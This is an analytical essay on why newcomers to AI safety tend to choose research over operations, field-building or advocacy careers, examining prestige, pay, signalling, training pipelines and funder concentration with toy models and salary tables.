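The person defending status as an explanation conceded that the case for it wasn't very scientific, but argued that some behaviour is hard to account for without it, such as communities becoming extreme in their beliefs for no apparent intellectual reason. A third participant thought status played only a small part and offered other explanations. For instance, if moderate members leave a group, those who remain will be more extreme on average even if nobody has changed their mind.

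Research on status does exist, despite complaints that there is none. *The evolution of prestige* gives a definition and a theory of prestige, and *Status* (2022) is an issue of the Russell Sage Foundation's social science journal about what status is and why it matters for inequality. But this general research doesn't show that a particular graduate chose AI safety research because of its status.

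People's own accounts of their motives may not reveal much about whether prestige influenced them. In the discussion of *Evolution did a surprising good job at aligning humans...to social status*, one participant imagined Bob, who wants to be a film star and looks status-seeking to everyone else, but probably doesn't feel that way himself. Similarly, a young researcher might sincerely say that they work on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, because it is fascinating. That could be the whole explanation, or they might find it fascinating partly because everyone they admire works on it.

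People can pursue status for unselfish reasons. In the discussion of freedomandutility's post, Brad West pointed out that standing in effective altruism gives people access to the movement's connections, influence and money. Someone who cared only about reducing AI risk might seek a prestigious job so that they could later raise funds for a project.

These objections are mainly about why people choose jobs. They are weaker against the claim that research has more prestige, which could be true even if nobody chose a job because of it. Researchers could test this claim by surveying people in the field about whom they respect, without guessing at anyone's motives.

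### Evidence that would help

None of the rankings described above is based on a survey of how people in AI safety rate different jobs, or on any other systematic measurement. When Kaleem wondered in the 2023 discussion how to examine these claims less subjectively, nobody pointed to a study.

A survey modeled on the study of Chicago lawyers could ask people in AI safety how much they respect a senior researcher, a head of operations, a grantmaker, a lobbyist and a founder, all with similar experience. It should separately ask how useful they think each job is, since someone who respects researchers because research seems most useful isn't making the mistake that Vaughan described. It should also ask how much they think *other* people respect each job, since newcomers may act on what they believe their peers admire, and they could be wrong.

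Such ratings would still need careful interpretation. Sociologists have surveyed occupational prestige for decades, and some concluded that the scores were mainly imprecise measures of an occupation's socioeconomic position. If research scored highest in AI safety, that might partly reflect its pay. People might also say out of politeness that they respect everyone equally. Asking them which of two people they would invite to a small private dinner would make this harder.

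Counting who speaks at the field's conferences, who joins advisory boards and whose judgement other people cite would avoid the problem of polite answers. Talks and citations would favour researchers even if everyone admired operations staff just as much, because researchers produce papers to discuss and cite. Invitations to give general advice would be more informative, since a good manager or grantmaker could receive them too.

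An experiment could test whether prestige affects career choices by offering people two imaginary jobs, one in research and one in operations, with the same pay, hours and security. Some people would choose research simply because they enjoy it more. To separate that from prestige, the experimenter could tell half of the participants that their peers would know which job they had taken, and the other half that nobody would know. If 60% chose research in private and 75% did so when their peers would know, the 15-point difference would be evidence that other people's opinion mattered. If the two figures were the same, the experiment would not support the idea that people choose research to impress their peers.

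## Why do newcomers keep choosing research?

Research may have more prestige than most of the work that supports it, but people could choose it for other reasons. A computing graduate who becomes a researcher may want respect, a high salary, a paper to show employers or an interesting problem. Each explanation implies something different about who will choose research and when.

| Possible cause | What to expect if it matters |
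|---|---|
| Prestige | More people choose research when their peers will know what they chose |
| Signalling | People who want other careers still do research first, to have something to show employers |
| Pay | The preference for research shrinks where salaries are similar |
| Degrees in computing and mathematics | The preference is weaker among people who studied other subjects |
| Interest in the problems | People choose research even in private and for less money |
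| Skills that transfer to other employers | The preference is strongest among people who may leave AI safety |
| Career advice | Choices change after the advice changes |
| Copying others | People from the same university or course make similar choices, whatever their backgrounds |

Several of these reasons could apply to the same person. Someone might have a computing degree, hear from friends that a research fellowship is the obvious next step, and become fascinated by the work once they start.

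Signalling is probably the least familiar idea in the table. In 1973 the economist Michael Spence showed how a qualification can be worth getting even if it teaches nothing. Suppose productive workers are worth 2 to an employer and other workers are worth 1, but employers can't tell them apart. Getting a qualification takes effort equivalent to 0.75 in pay for productive workers and 1.5 for the others, who find it harder. If employers pay 2 to people with the qualification and 1 to people without it, productive workers end up with 1.25 if they get it, while the others would end up with 0.5. Anyone without it ends up with 1, so only productive workers get it, and employers can recognise them by it.

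A published paper could work in the same way, since a good researcher can write one with less effort than a weaker one can. Good operations work leaves less evidence of skill. MATS's job advertisement *Operations Generalist (Berkeley)* (2026) describes operations work as "largely invisible" when it goes well. A student who doesn't care about admiration might therefore still choose research because it is easier to prove that they are good at it.

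If this were the main reason, many people would do a research fellowship for the credential and then take another kind of job. Some do, and MATS reports that 10% of its fellows have co-founded organisations. But Kairos and Constellation, announcing their programme for generalists in *AI safety's biggest talent gap isn't researchers*, wrote that research fellows rarely move into non-research roles, though their evidence is anecdotal. If they are right, signalling explains why people start with research better than it explains why they stay.

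### An illustration with 1,000 people

The number of places on each path also affects what people choose. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 1,000 equally qualified people each choose either research or other work. Research has 60 places and other work has 20. Everyone values a place on either path equally, and a lottery on each path decides who gets in.

If 500 people picked each path, those who picked research would have a 12% chance and the rest would have a 4% chance. People would then switch to research until the chances were equal, which happens when 750 people pick research and 250 pick other work, because 60/750 and 20/250 are both 8%. Three-quarters of the people would then have chosen research, even though nobody admires it more than other work.

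Now suppose that prestige makes a research place worth twice as much as the other kind. People stop switching when the chance of a place multiplied by its worth is the same on both paths. If *R* is the number who pick research, this means

2 × 60/*R* = 20/(1,000 − *R*),

which gives an *R* of about 857. The other 143 people pick other work. The chance of a place is now 7% in research and 14% in other work, so people accept half the chance for a place they value twice as much.

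Prestige changed only 107 people's choices here. Most of the concentration arose because there were three times as many research places as other places. In AI safety the imbalance is larger, with roughly seven or eight research fellows for every fellow in other work. By the same reasoning, nearly nine in ten people would choose research even if they valued both kinds of place equally. The large majority of newcomers choosing research is therefore weak evidence that prestige influences their choice.

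The chances of success are more informative. In the illustration, the ratio of the two chances depends only on how much people value each kind of place, not on how many places there are. So if prestige draws people to research, equally qualified people should succeed less often there than in other work.

Finding such a gap still wouldn't show that prestige was the cause. Higher pay or more interesting work could also make a research place worth twice as much, and the numbers would be the same. People might also choose research because they overestimate their chances.

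### What acceptance rates leave out

The few non-research programmes with published acceptance rates accept a smaller share of applicants than MATS does. This seems to suggest the opposite, but the rates cover everyone who applied, and the test requires comparing equally qualified people.

In the illustration, suppose that prestige has drawn 857 people to research and 300 of them are good enough, which is more than enough to fill the 60 places. If only 10 of the 143 applicants for other work are good enough, the organisers accept all 10 and leave 10 places empty. Both paths then have a published acceptance rate of 7%, but a qualified person has a 20% chance of a place in research and is certain of one in other work.

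Kairos and Constellation say that research posts attract dozens of qualified applicants, while non-research posts often attract hundreds of applications but no more than five from qualified people. If so, a qualified person would have much better odds outside research, as the prestige explanation requires. However, they counted only people familiar with AI safety as qualified, and people often gain that familiarity on research fellowships. The gap could come from a lack of training for other work, even if plenty of people would like to do it.

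Acceptance rates also change for reasons unrelated to the choice between research and other work. Kairos (2026), which runs the SPAR fellowship, reports 6,000 applications for its latest round, up from 2,400 six months earlier. Many applicants said that recent events had prompted their interest, such as the AI model Claude Mythos or AI agents breaking into the company Hugging Face. If a programme had a fixed number of places, an increase of that size would cut its acceptance rate by 60%. Kairos thinks that more of the applications are now weak, although the number of strong ones has also risen.

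In practice, people can also apply to both kinds of programme. In the illustration everyone has to choose one, so an application shows which path a person prefers. A graduate who applies to six research fellowships and two field-building programmes may simply have found more research fellowships to apply to.

### Pay

Researchers seem to earn more on average, as 80,000 Hours found when it compared typical technical and field-building jobs. Current advertisements show how large the difference can be, although few of the jobs match closely. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, has advertised for a *Member of Technical Staff, Research* and a *Director of Operations*. The other two research jobs are *Researcher, Misalignment Research* and *Researcher, Agent Safety Training and Evaluations*, both at OpenAI. MATS has advertised an operations job and two management jobs, *Research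 Manager (Berkeley, London)* and *Program Manager*.

| Employer | Job | Advertised annual pay |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Researcher, agent safety | $380,000–$500,000, plus equity |
| OpenAI | Researcher, misalignment | $295,000–$445,000, plus equity |
| METR | Researcher | $250,000–$450,000 |
| METR | Director of operations | $285,000–$335,000 |
| MATS | Research manager, Berkeley | $130,000–$200,000 |
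| MATS | Programme manager | $130,000–$200,000 |
| Kairos | Generalist | $105,000–$145,000, up to $200,000 in the San Francisco Bay Area |
| MATS | Operations generalist, Berkeley | About $94,000–$135,000 |

The last figure assumes a 40-hour week all year at the advertised $45 to $65 an hour. The METR figures come from copies of the advertisements on job boards, and other copies list different figures. One copy of the research advertisement, from March 2026, lists about $286,000 to $503,000, and one of the operations advertisement, from August 2025, lists about $296,000 to $341,000.

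A METR researcher on the lowest advertised salary would earn nearly twice as much as a MATS operations generalist on the highest. But METR pays more than most non-profits, and its *Careers* page describes its base salaries as competitive with those of the top AI companies. Comparing salaries within METR is fairer, though the research job is open to researchers with a range of experience, while the director heads a department. The director's minimum salary is higher than the researcher's, but the maximum is more than $100,000 lower. Older METR advertisements showed a similar pattern, offering $180,000 to $420,000 for research engineers and $209,000 to $276,000 for a head of operations.

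This partly supports Żurek's argument in *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*. She writes that people in a company or a political party compete for leadership because it brings more money, status and visibility. In AI safety, she argues, founding or leading an organisation often brings no more reward than technical research, despite carrying more risk and responsibility.

MATS offers research managers and programme managers the same pay in Berkeley, so a newcomer choosing between those two jobs has no financial reason to prefer the one closer to research. Pay probably matters more to someone choosing between an AI company's research team and a non-profit's operations team.

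The advertisements show a gap in pay, but not how much it influences people. In early 2022, a person who had hired operations staff for organisations linked to effective altruism wrote that in-person operations jobs offered relatively low pay and status, mostly in very expensive cities. This person thought a student comparing salaries in San Francisco would have a strong reason to go into technical work. Because the operations jobs were low in both pay and status, this account doesn't completely separate the two causes.

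Pay also cannot explain why people choose AI safety research when other jobs in the AI industry pay as much or more. Someone who wanted only money would have little reason to care whether a research job involved safety.

### Skills and interests

People with computing degrees can use much more of their training in technical research than in events or recruitment. One reader on the Effective Altruism Forum wondered whether so many people pursued research partly because technical skills were more common than people skills in the movement. If so, the concentration begins before anyone compares jobs, because the first people to hear about AI safety are disproportionately those who could become technical researchers.

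A law graduate doesn't need a computing degree to do policy research, such as writing about liability for AI companies, or to run a fellowship. If law graduates also strongly prefer the research job, computing degrees can't fully explain why newcomers choose research. But law graduates have spent years writing about legal problems, so they may prefer research because of their own training.

Newcomers may also choose research because its skills are easier to use outside AI safety. A machine-learning researcher who leaves the field can apply to technology companies, while a field-builder's knowledge of which mentors to invite to a fellowship has little value elsewhere. Other skills from non-research work do transfer, such as managing people and budgets. *The career and the community* (2019), an essay on careers in effective altruism, argues that experience of leading one team is useful for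 leading most others. Fear of being stuck in AI safety is therefore a better reason to avoid field-building than to avoid management, but nobody in this debate offers evidence that newcomers think about this risk.

Interest is a plausible reason for choosing research, but it is hard to distinguish from familiarity. In 2024 a technical researcher received an offer to co-direct the Cambridge AI Safety Hub, which supports people entering the field, and almost turned it down. They enjoyed research, were reasonably good at it and thought it mattered, so they saw no reason to look further. Even after accepting, they planned to return to research after a year, perhaps through a PhD. But they found that they enjoyed running an organisation and managing a team more, and a year later they were managing hiring and programmes at a larger organisation.

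Until then, this person had preferred research to jobs they had never tried. Other newcomers may do the same, because a degree gives them years of practice at solving technical problems and perhaps none at managing people. But people whose move out of research went badly have less reason to write about it, so this one success doesn't show that most researchers would enjoy management. The former researcher also listed good reasons to stay in research, such as having an outstanding record or believing that AI will soon automate the work, which would make human research most valuable now.

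### Overconfidence

Too many people may enter research because they overestimate how well they will do. Camerer and Lovallo's *Overconfidence and Excess Entry* (1999) tested this idea with a game about starting a business. In each round, players separately decided whether to enter a market with room for only a few of them. Entrants who ranked high enough shared $50, with more for the higher ranks, and every other entrant lost $10. Players who stayed out neither gained nor lost money.

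If a market had room for four and nine people entered, the four winners would gain a total of $50 and the five losers would lose a total of $50, so the entrants would break even overall. With more than nine entrants, they would lose money overall. A random draw decided the ranking in some rounds, and the players' later performance on puzzles or a quiz decided it in others.

More people entered when the ranking depended on skill. The difference was largest in sessions advertised as paying more to people who did well at a quiz. These sessions attracted people who thought they were good at quizzes, and the entrants typically lost money as a group. The players predicted the number of entrants fairly well, so they knew the market would be crowded, but they seem to have forgotten that the other players had also volunteered because they were confident. Camerer and Lovallo called this mistake "reference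 group neglect".

A student who was the best mathematician at their university could overestimate their chances of getting into MATS, where many other applicants were the best at theirs. The Non-Trivial graduate may have made the same mistake in expecting the next step to be fairly easy after one selective programme. *The career and the community* says that its author also once believed getting into AI safety would be easy, an impression that came mostly from other students.

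But the experiment doesn't explain why people choose research over other work. Its players could stay out and keep their money, while a newcomer who avoids research has to compete for some other job. If people are equally overconfident about their research and management skills, too many will apply for both kinds of work. Overconfidence will favour research only if people overestimate their research skills more.

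A different explanation of the experiment fits AI safety better. Grieco and Hogarth argue, with support from their own experiment, that people like taking uncertain chances in areas where they feel competent, and that overconfidence "plays no role". On their account, a mathematics graduate might prefer an uncertain contest in machine learning to an equally uncertain one in fundraising, even if they judged the odds in both accurately. This would lead people with technical training to prefer research.

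Applying with a poor chance of success may also be sensible. Losing entrants in the experiment paid $10, whereas a rejected fellowship applicant loses some hours of work but keeps answers that will be useful for the next application. Fellowships could measure overconfidence directly by asking applicants to estimate their chance of an offer and comparing the average estimate with the acceptance rate.

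### Advice and example

Newcomers often learn which careers are worth having from people who have already chosen one. *The career and the community* describes how this can go wrong with jobs at effective altruism organisations, and its argument carries over easily to research. The people who give advice are usually older, well connected and employed in the jobs they recommend. They sincerely think the work is important and don't want to disparage their friends' careers. Each organisation also encourages as many people as possible to apply, since it wants the best candidates.

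Newcomers see hundreds of others applying for research jobs and assume that so many people can't be wrong. Economists call this an information cascade. Each person treats earlier people's choices as evidence, and their own choice becomes evidence for those who come later. The extra applications also make the jobs more selective, and therefore more prestigious.

This would change the result of the illustration with 1,000 people, in which people leave a path when it becomes crowded because their chances fall. If they instead take a crowd as a sign of quality, a falling acceptance rate may attract more of them. A small initial preference for research could then grow without any change in pay or in the work.

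The essay doesn't test any of this, and its author warned that many of its claims lacked support. It gives one example, the decline of earning to give, which Vaughan had also noticed. Earning to give became uncool once people thought it less useful than they had hoped, even though no leading figure had openly disparaged it. But the new arguments might have persuaded people to abandon it, with little copying involved.

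### The organisers of university groups

Students who run AI safety groups at universities know what field-building is like, because they already recruit members, plan events and teach courses. Yet most of them plan to become researchers, according to Żurek. She says this is because they usually study computing or a related subject, and because technical jobs tend to pay better.

Kairos and Constellation report the same pattern at Pathfinder, a fellowship Kairos runs for these organisers. They say the vast majority of its fellows still intend to pursue research careers, but they included Pathfinder in their count of about 300 people training for non-research work. Pathfinder now supports more than 100 organisers a semester, so a substantial share of the 300 may be future researchers.

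These organisers have already tried field-building, so unfamiliarity with it can't explain their plans. Pay and degrees can, but that is Żurek's own explanation, not something she reports hearing from organisers. Prestige or advice could also explain the plans. *The short timelines strategy for AI safety university groups*, a guide for organisers, recommends that those who do impactful research not give up full-time research to do more organising. It also points out that the most impactful careers to come out of these groups have often been the organisers' own. Some organisers may also have always seen field-building as something to do while they were students.

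The career plans of students who run university groups matter because other students may copy them. According to *Help us launch AI safety university groups*, people working on catastrophic risks named university groups more often than any other influence on their careers in a 2023 survey. A student who first encounters AI safety through a group run by a future researcher might reasonably assume that working in the field means doing research.

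The evidence for most of these causes shows that they exist, but not that they affect newcomers' choices. Pay and training have the firmest support, because advertisements show that research can pay more and organisers' degrees suit them to technical work. Signalling is plausible because employers look for papers and fellowships. The evidence for prestige is people's impressions of who gets respect, and the evidence for copying and overconfidence is mainly an essay and experiments on people other than these newcomers. Nobody has shown how many newcomers would choose differently if any one of these causes disappeared.

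Recent changes don't settle the matter either. Kairos says that many more people have begun moving from research into generalist work since April 2026, when it helped to publicise the shortage. It gives no figures, and it was hiring generalists at the time of writing. New training programmes for generalists also opened in those months, and more places can attract people without any change in prestige. With 40 other places instead of 20, the number choosing research in the illustration would fall from 857 to 750, even if everyone still thought a research place was worth twice as much as any other.

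## How do training, funding and hiring steer people towards research?

Newcomers to AI safety can easily find a series of research programmes, each of which prepares people for the next, but those who want other kinds of jobs mostly have to plan their own path. This could push people towards research even if nobody cared about prestige.

### The research route

The usual route into the field runs from BlueDot through ARENA and SPAR to MATS, and then to a junior research job. *A complete overview of our AI safety talent pipelines*, a forum post, recommends this route to beginners and warns that MATS applicants with no other experience have little chance of getting in.

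BlueDot's introductory courses teach the main arguments about AI risk. ARENA (the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator) teaches the machine-learning engineering that technical jobs require. SPAR participants may finish with a first piece of research and a mentor who can vouch for them.

MATS offers much more. According to MATS (2026), fellows in its autumn cohort spend ten weeks mainly in Berkeley or London, with mentors from organisations such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Redwood Research. They receive $5,000 a month to live on and $8,000 a month for computing, or about $11,500 and $18,500 over the ten weeks, as well as housing, meals and travel. When a fellow later applies for a junior research job, the employer can read their project and ask a well-known researcher about them.

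For *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* (2026), Asya Bergal, a grantmaker at Coefficient Giving, asked several people how they got into the field. One of them, Marius Hobbhahn, had started doing AI safety research alongside a PhD and wanted to do more, but worried about money and about giving up a stable career. A personal grant settled those worries, and he found it encouraging that someone had bet money on him. He paused the PhD and joined MATS, where he had time to run experiments and met some of the first members of Apollo Research, which he later founded. He says Apollo "definitely wouldn't exist without MATS".

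Contacts mattered more for Adam Kaufman. He joined a reading group run by Harvard's AI safety society and talked to Buck Shlegeris, the head of Redwood, at a retreat. He then did MATS at Redwood, took time off university and stayed on as an employee. He thinks he probably wouldn't have the job without that conversation.

Bergal chose these people because she admires their work, and she says the selection is somewhat cherry-picked. It leaves out people who took the same steps and never found a job. The route is also less orderly than the list of programmes suggests. Neel Nanda, now a senior researcher at Google DeepMind, did three research internships in a row after his degree to find out whether the work suited him.

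Some people get stuck near the end of the talent pipeline. *A complete overview of our AI safety talent pipelines* describes "fellowship hopping", in which people take one fellowship after another instead of a permanent job. Most are also applying for jobs, and a research fellowship at least gives them an income and a mentor while they look.

### What generalists do instead

Kairos and Constellation say a future generalist typically runs a strong university group and then hopes a field-building organisation will hire them directly. They estimated in April 2026 that existing field-building programmes led to only five to ten such hires a year. They also think research fellowships tend to turn people who are open to several careers into researchers, which would help explain why so few fellows move into other work. Someone who spends ten weeks on experiments will leave with better research skills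 and more friends who are researchers.

Training beginners in operations is also riskier for the host organisation. A weak research project usually wastes some of a mentor's time, whereas a beginner who mishandles contracts or salaries can do serious damage. In an online discussion of entry routes, one person suggested this as a reason why organisations don't take operations interns, and another had heard from organisations that they were reluctant to accept inexperienced people. This reluctance makes it hard for beginners to get the experience they need to be hired.

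Some people manage without a programme. Rachel Weinberg studied AI safety for a semester, decided she wasn't interested in research and worked as a web developer. Before that she had helped with a conference called Future Forum. The team was small and disorganised, which made it easier to stand out by taking on responsibility. After running another conference, she founded The Curve, which brings together people who disagree about AI. She doubts she would have felt qualified to do it if she hadn't lived in the San Francisco Bay Area.

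Weinberg's path is hard to copy because it depended on being nearby when a conference needed help. Żurek had an easier first step. She had organised effective altruism groups and won a place on the Astra Fellowship's field-building track, which gave her six months of full-time work, a mentor and contacts in the Bay Area. She can't imagine becoming a field-builder from outside the community without a similar opportunity.

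Experienced people can have the same difficulty. One reader of *A complete overview of our AI safety talent pipelines*, a mid-career generalist at a conventional grantmaking organisation, applied for a Coefficient Giving job advertised on LinkedIn. Coefficient Giving turned the reader down for what the reader called an "obvious lack of field signal", meaning that nothing on the application showed involvement in AI safety. The rejection included detailed feedback but no suggestions about where to go next. A college classmate who happened to work there offered some, and the reader then took a BlueDot course. The reader thought this would have been very unlikely without the classmate.

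### What the money pays for

80,000 Hours calls Coefficient Giving the largest funder of AI safety work. According to its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026.

A large part of this money goes to field-building. Bergal works on the capacity-building team, which tries to get more talented people working on catastrophic risks, now mostly AI. It gave away more than $150 million in 2025. That would be about 43% of the $351 million if all of it counted, but the team also funds some work on other risks.

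The table shows some of Coefficient Giving's grants, together with the total for the Long-Term Future Fund, which has made small grants since 2017.

| Recipient | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Resolution | $160 million | A new organisation for alignment research |
| Redwood Research | More than $70 million over two years | Expanding a technical research lab |
| Epoch AI | $68 million over three years | Data, tests of AI models and work on the economics of AI |
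| ERA | £1.88 million | Two research fellowships and a conference |
| ARENA | £845,790 | Training in machine-learning engineering |
| Long-Term Future Fund's grantees | Just under $35 million in more than 820 grants | Individuals and early-stage projects |

The grants to ARENA and ERA came from the capacity-building budget, according to the grant descriptions copied in Longterm Wiki's *Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator* and *ERA*. Field-building money therefore pays for some of the training that produces researchers, so the sum of field-building grants is not the total spent on non-research careers. Redwood's $70 million is also not all money for researchers, because a growing lab needs people to recruit staff and manage its finances.

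These totals show that research organisations receive very large grants and that field-building is also well funded. They aren't broken down by job, so they can't show what share of the money pays researchers' salaries.

Individuals can also apply for money. Coefficient Giving offers scholarships and funds group organisers, career development and career changes. The Long-Term Future Fund, run by EA Funds, made grants averaging a little over $40,000. It is now closing, and EA Funds is replacing it with a Transformative AI Fund, which starts with about $1 million and will usually make grants of less than $150,000.

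EA Funds thinks the field has plenty of ways to find and train people but far fewer to help them start organisations. It was asking for donations to fill this gap, so it had a reason to emphasise it. Still, its example is plausible. A would-be founder may spend months raising money without knowing whether they will get it, then take a secure job or start a PhD because they need an income. A research fellow knows the size and end date of their stipend before starting. Someone who cared equally about doing research and founding an organisation could reasonably prefer the fellowship.

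### Depending on one funder

The *AI safety funder bulletin* (2026) lists 11 funders and roughly estimates their grants. The 2025 estimates total about $550 million, of which Coefficient Giving gave $400 million, or a little over 70%. For 2026 its expected share falls to about 56%, even though its giving more than doubles, because other funders are growing faster. Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors, goes from $60 million to an expected $350 million, and the OpenAI Foundation from nothing to an expected $250 million. Some money is counted twice, since one funder may give to another, and the 2026 figures are partly guesses.

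When one funder provides most of the money, projects it won't support have few other sources of funding. Żurek says that Coefficient Giving doesn't fund some broad groups of projects because of constraints on how it positions itself. Someone who wanted to run one of those projects might take a research job instead, and an observer could easily mistake that choice for a preference for research.

The funder's internal decisions also affect who can apply. Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* on AI governance offered money for research, training and organisations' general costs. After the call closed in January 2026, Coefficient Giving's staff spent more of their time looking for gaps themselves. It still expected to give more money to governance, but people who didn't know any grantmakers had one fewer way to reach them with an idea.

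Personal contacts may matter even more for the largest grants. The *AI safety funder bulletin* says that Coefficient Giving usually finds grants through its own research rather than through applications. Coefficient Giving approved $10 million for a mathematics institute 12 days after first speaking to its founder, Jacob Tsimerman. Tsimerman has won a Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, so his ability was easy to check. Grantmakers would probably need longer to assess an unknown person who wanted to run conferences, however able. Staff time is the main limit on Coefficient Giving's grantmaking, so people who are quick to assess are more attractive.

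The funder reaches many people early in their careers. In a 2023 survey, it asked people who worked on catastrophic risks, or were likely to, to name the four most important influences on their careers. According to *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, 60% named a programme or organisation that the capacity-building team was funding. MATS came up only six times among 329 respondents, though it was still small in the years the survey mainly covers. The 60% is probably too high for the field as a whole, because the team found some respondents through organisations it funded, and people may have been more likely to mention those organisations when the funder was asking.

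But grantmakers' influence over careers doesn't necessarily push people towards research. Bergal wrote the essay partly because she and her colleagues seemed more enthusiastic about field-building than the people who might do it. If she is right, grantmakers who want to fund more field-building may have too few applicants.

### Why fund research before advocacy?

One critic estimated that US AI governance had three researchers for every advocate, and argued that advocates should outnumber researchers. The critic's best guess about the cause was that most grantmakers had come from academic-style research organisations and might fund research because they understood it better and felt comfortable with it.

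The critic inferred this motive from the grantmakers' backgrounds and the balance of their grants. Luke Muehlhauser, a senior grantmaker at Coefficient Giving, gave a different explanation in a comment (lukeprog, 2024, *lukeprog's Quick takes*). He wrote that most of the funder's money in this area had gone to developing talent and producing basic knowledge, rather than to campaigns for particular measures, because nobody knew how large the risk from AI was, which dangers mattered most or what would reduce them.

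An older post, *Our AI governance grantmaking so far*, used the same reasoning when Coefficient Giving was still called Open Philanthropy. The funder looked for research that would show which policy goals were worth pursuing. It also supported advocacy for goals it had already decided were good, such as better methods for gaining confidence in advanced AI systems.

If licensing for AI developers turns out to be badly designed, a successful campaign for it could leave the country with a harmful law that is hard to repeal. A disappointing research paper would do much less damage. This gives even a grantmaker who has spent years in politics a reason to fund research first.

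Both explanations predict more money for research, so funding amounts can't show which is right. A better test would be to give the same proposals to grantmakers with research backgrounds and grantmakers with advocacy backgrounds. If those from advocacy approved many more campaigns, background would seem to affect funding decisions, although either group could be mistaken.

Other funders make different choices. Longview Philanthropy's *Join 2000 people donating through the ECF* says its AI team supported US policy advocacy as an underfunded priority in 2025. This could mean that Coefficient Giving had undervalued advocacy. But some groups also need several funders for political reasons, so more money from Coefficient Giving alone wouldn't be enough. It has argued that right-of-centre groups benefit from recognisably right-of-centre donors, and groups working on European policy from European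 donors.

### A loop

In 2025, the Non-Trivial graduate who looked into how people enter the field thought that training and hiring reinforced each other. Most full-time programmes train researchers, so they choose people who are good at research and eager to do it. Those people make contacts, gain evidence of their commitment and are more likely to stay in AI safety. When an organisation later wants a manager or an advocate, former research fellows look like the safest candidates. Newcomers see who gets hired, conclude that research is the way in, and apply to research programmes too.

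Good evidence supports the first step of this loop. For instance, MATS gave soft skills the least weight when it scored applications for its empirical track, so it could have rejected a future head of operations who had excellent soft skills.

The programmes may not be what keeps people in the field. People who work through several rounds of applications are unusually determined, and many would probably have found a way to stay without them. Eighty per cent of earlier MATS participants went on to work in AI safety, but Żurek is wary of assuming that this is typical of other fellowships, especially short or remote ones.

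A fellowship may also be weaker evidence of commitment than employers think. *A complete overview of our AI safety talent pipelines* says that many people who get into research programmes don't care that much about reducing existential risk, and that some would rather work at an AI company than at a safety organisation. If so, employers who use a fellowship to judge mission alignment will sometimes choose the less committed candidate.

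Some former research fellows work in other jobs. Max Nadeau, whom Bergal interviewed, taught at a machine-learning bootcamp and interned at Redwood before becoming a grantmaker. Catherine Brewer did two fellowships before becoming a grantmaker. Żurek believes that many leaders of AI safety non-profits are or were researchers, though she has no statistics. She adds that incubators, which help people found organisations, usually want founders with some credibility, and that people usually get it through research.

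None of this shows that employers unfairly prefer researchers. Grantmakers who fund technical work have to understand it, so Nadeau's research experience was probably useful. If most people in the field started in research, most of its managers will have too, even if employers ignore research experience.

Personal contacts could have a similar effect outside research. In *The Cost of a Closed Loop*, a pseudonymous product designer describes trying to enter an area where AI safety and animal welfare overlap. One organisation rejected the designer three times in nine months, put the designer's project in its fundraising material, and then asked for volunteer graphic design work. The designer kept seeing the same people become fellows, then teachers on the programmes, and then founders.

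The designer believes these programmes favour people who know each other, and men in particular. The account names no organisations, so nobody can check their side, and they may have had good reasons for the rejections. Still, programmes for other kinds of work can also come to favour insiders, so adding more of them wouldn't necessarily help outsiders.

There is least evidence about what newcomers conclude. The graduate saw thousands of people applying to research fellowships and very few writing to organisations to ask about other work. Newcomers may think research is the only way in, as the graduate did for a time. Or they may apply to fellowships because these have a form and a deadline, while nobody has told them whom to ask about other work.

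### Two applicants for a management job

The graduate illustrated the employers' part of the loop with two applicants for a senior job managing people. Applicant A wanted to be a researcher, did MATS, worked in AI safety research and rose to research manager. Applicant B always wanted to manage people, did an MBA at a competitive business school and became a manager at a technology company. B discovered AI safety mid-career and perhaps started a local group or pledged 10% of their income to charity. The graduate thought many employers would still consider A more committed for having done MATS, even though it was simply part of A's research career.

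Rohin Shah, the Google DeepMind researcher who considers leadership the field's highest-status role, replied that he would choose A if he had to decide on this information alone. He said he could train A to be an adequate people manager, as he had done with others, but couldn't give B enough technical understanding to decide which work mattered most. He also pointed out that people managers at technology companies often have technical degrees.

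A former civil servant who teaches mathematics at a university agreed. In their experience, technical staff can learn to lead if they get small responsibilities first, then larger ones, with honest feedback. Teaching technical skills to non-technical people was much harder. They had once taught mathematics to a non-technical group at an effective altruism organisation, and every student dropped out. They wanted to see a successful example before trying again. One class is weak evidence, though, and the students may have had little time or no pressing need for mathematics.

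These replies are convincing for jobs that involve choosing between research projects, but much less so for running conferences or lobbying legislators. A lobbyist has to understand a bill's effects and know which legislators might support it. A machine-learning researcher could take years to learn those things, and there is no reason to assume they would learn them more easily than a political organiser would learn about AI.

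The example also makes A too strong. A has already managed researchers, so an employer could prefer A for that experience and ignore MATS. A fairer example would compare two people who have both run large events, only one of whom has done a research fellowship. Researchers could test whether the fellowship makes a difference by sending employers applications for an operations job that are identical except for the fellowship, and counting how many interviews each version receives.

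Shah also doubted that commitment was as important as the graduate thought. He had hired at least four people who looked less committed to effective altruism than either A or B. But he admitted that MATS gave applicants a different advantage, because he and his colleagues knew the programme and what doing well in it looked like. He thought they could easily have overlooked two or three of those four if whoever read their CVs hadn't recognised what made them stand out.

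Even employers who ask for little proof of commitment may favour a fellowship they recognise. This advantage comes from how well employers understand the credential, so it would shrink if they knew as much about the best operations training as they do about MATS.

### What a research filter does to other skills

The graduate argued that people who now do advocacy or run organisations first had to show they were among the top 5% of researchers, so they are probably now using their second-best skill. How much this matters depends on how often good researchers are also good managers.

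Suppose research skill and management skill both follow a bell curve among applicants, and a fellowship admits exactly the best 5% at research. Those people average 2.06 standard deviations above the mean in research. A standard deviation measures how much people differ, and someone one standard deviation above the mean is better than about 84% of people. The admitted group's average in management, also in standard deviations above the mean, is 2.06 times the correlation between the two skills, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they always go together.

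| | Correlation of 0.3 | Correlation of 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Average management skill of those admitted, in standard deviations above the mean | 0.62 | 1.24 |
| The same average as a percentile | About 73rd | About 89th |
| Share of the best 1% of managers whom the fellowship rejects | About 81% | About 52% |
| Chance that someone at the 94th percentile in research is in the top 1% for management | About 3 in 100 | About 4 in 100 |

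Nobody knows the real correlation between research ability and management ability. If it is 0.3, the people admitted are good managers on average, but far less exceptional at management than at research. If it is 0.6, choosing researchers is also a fairly good way of choosing managers.

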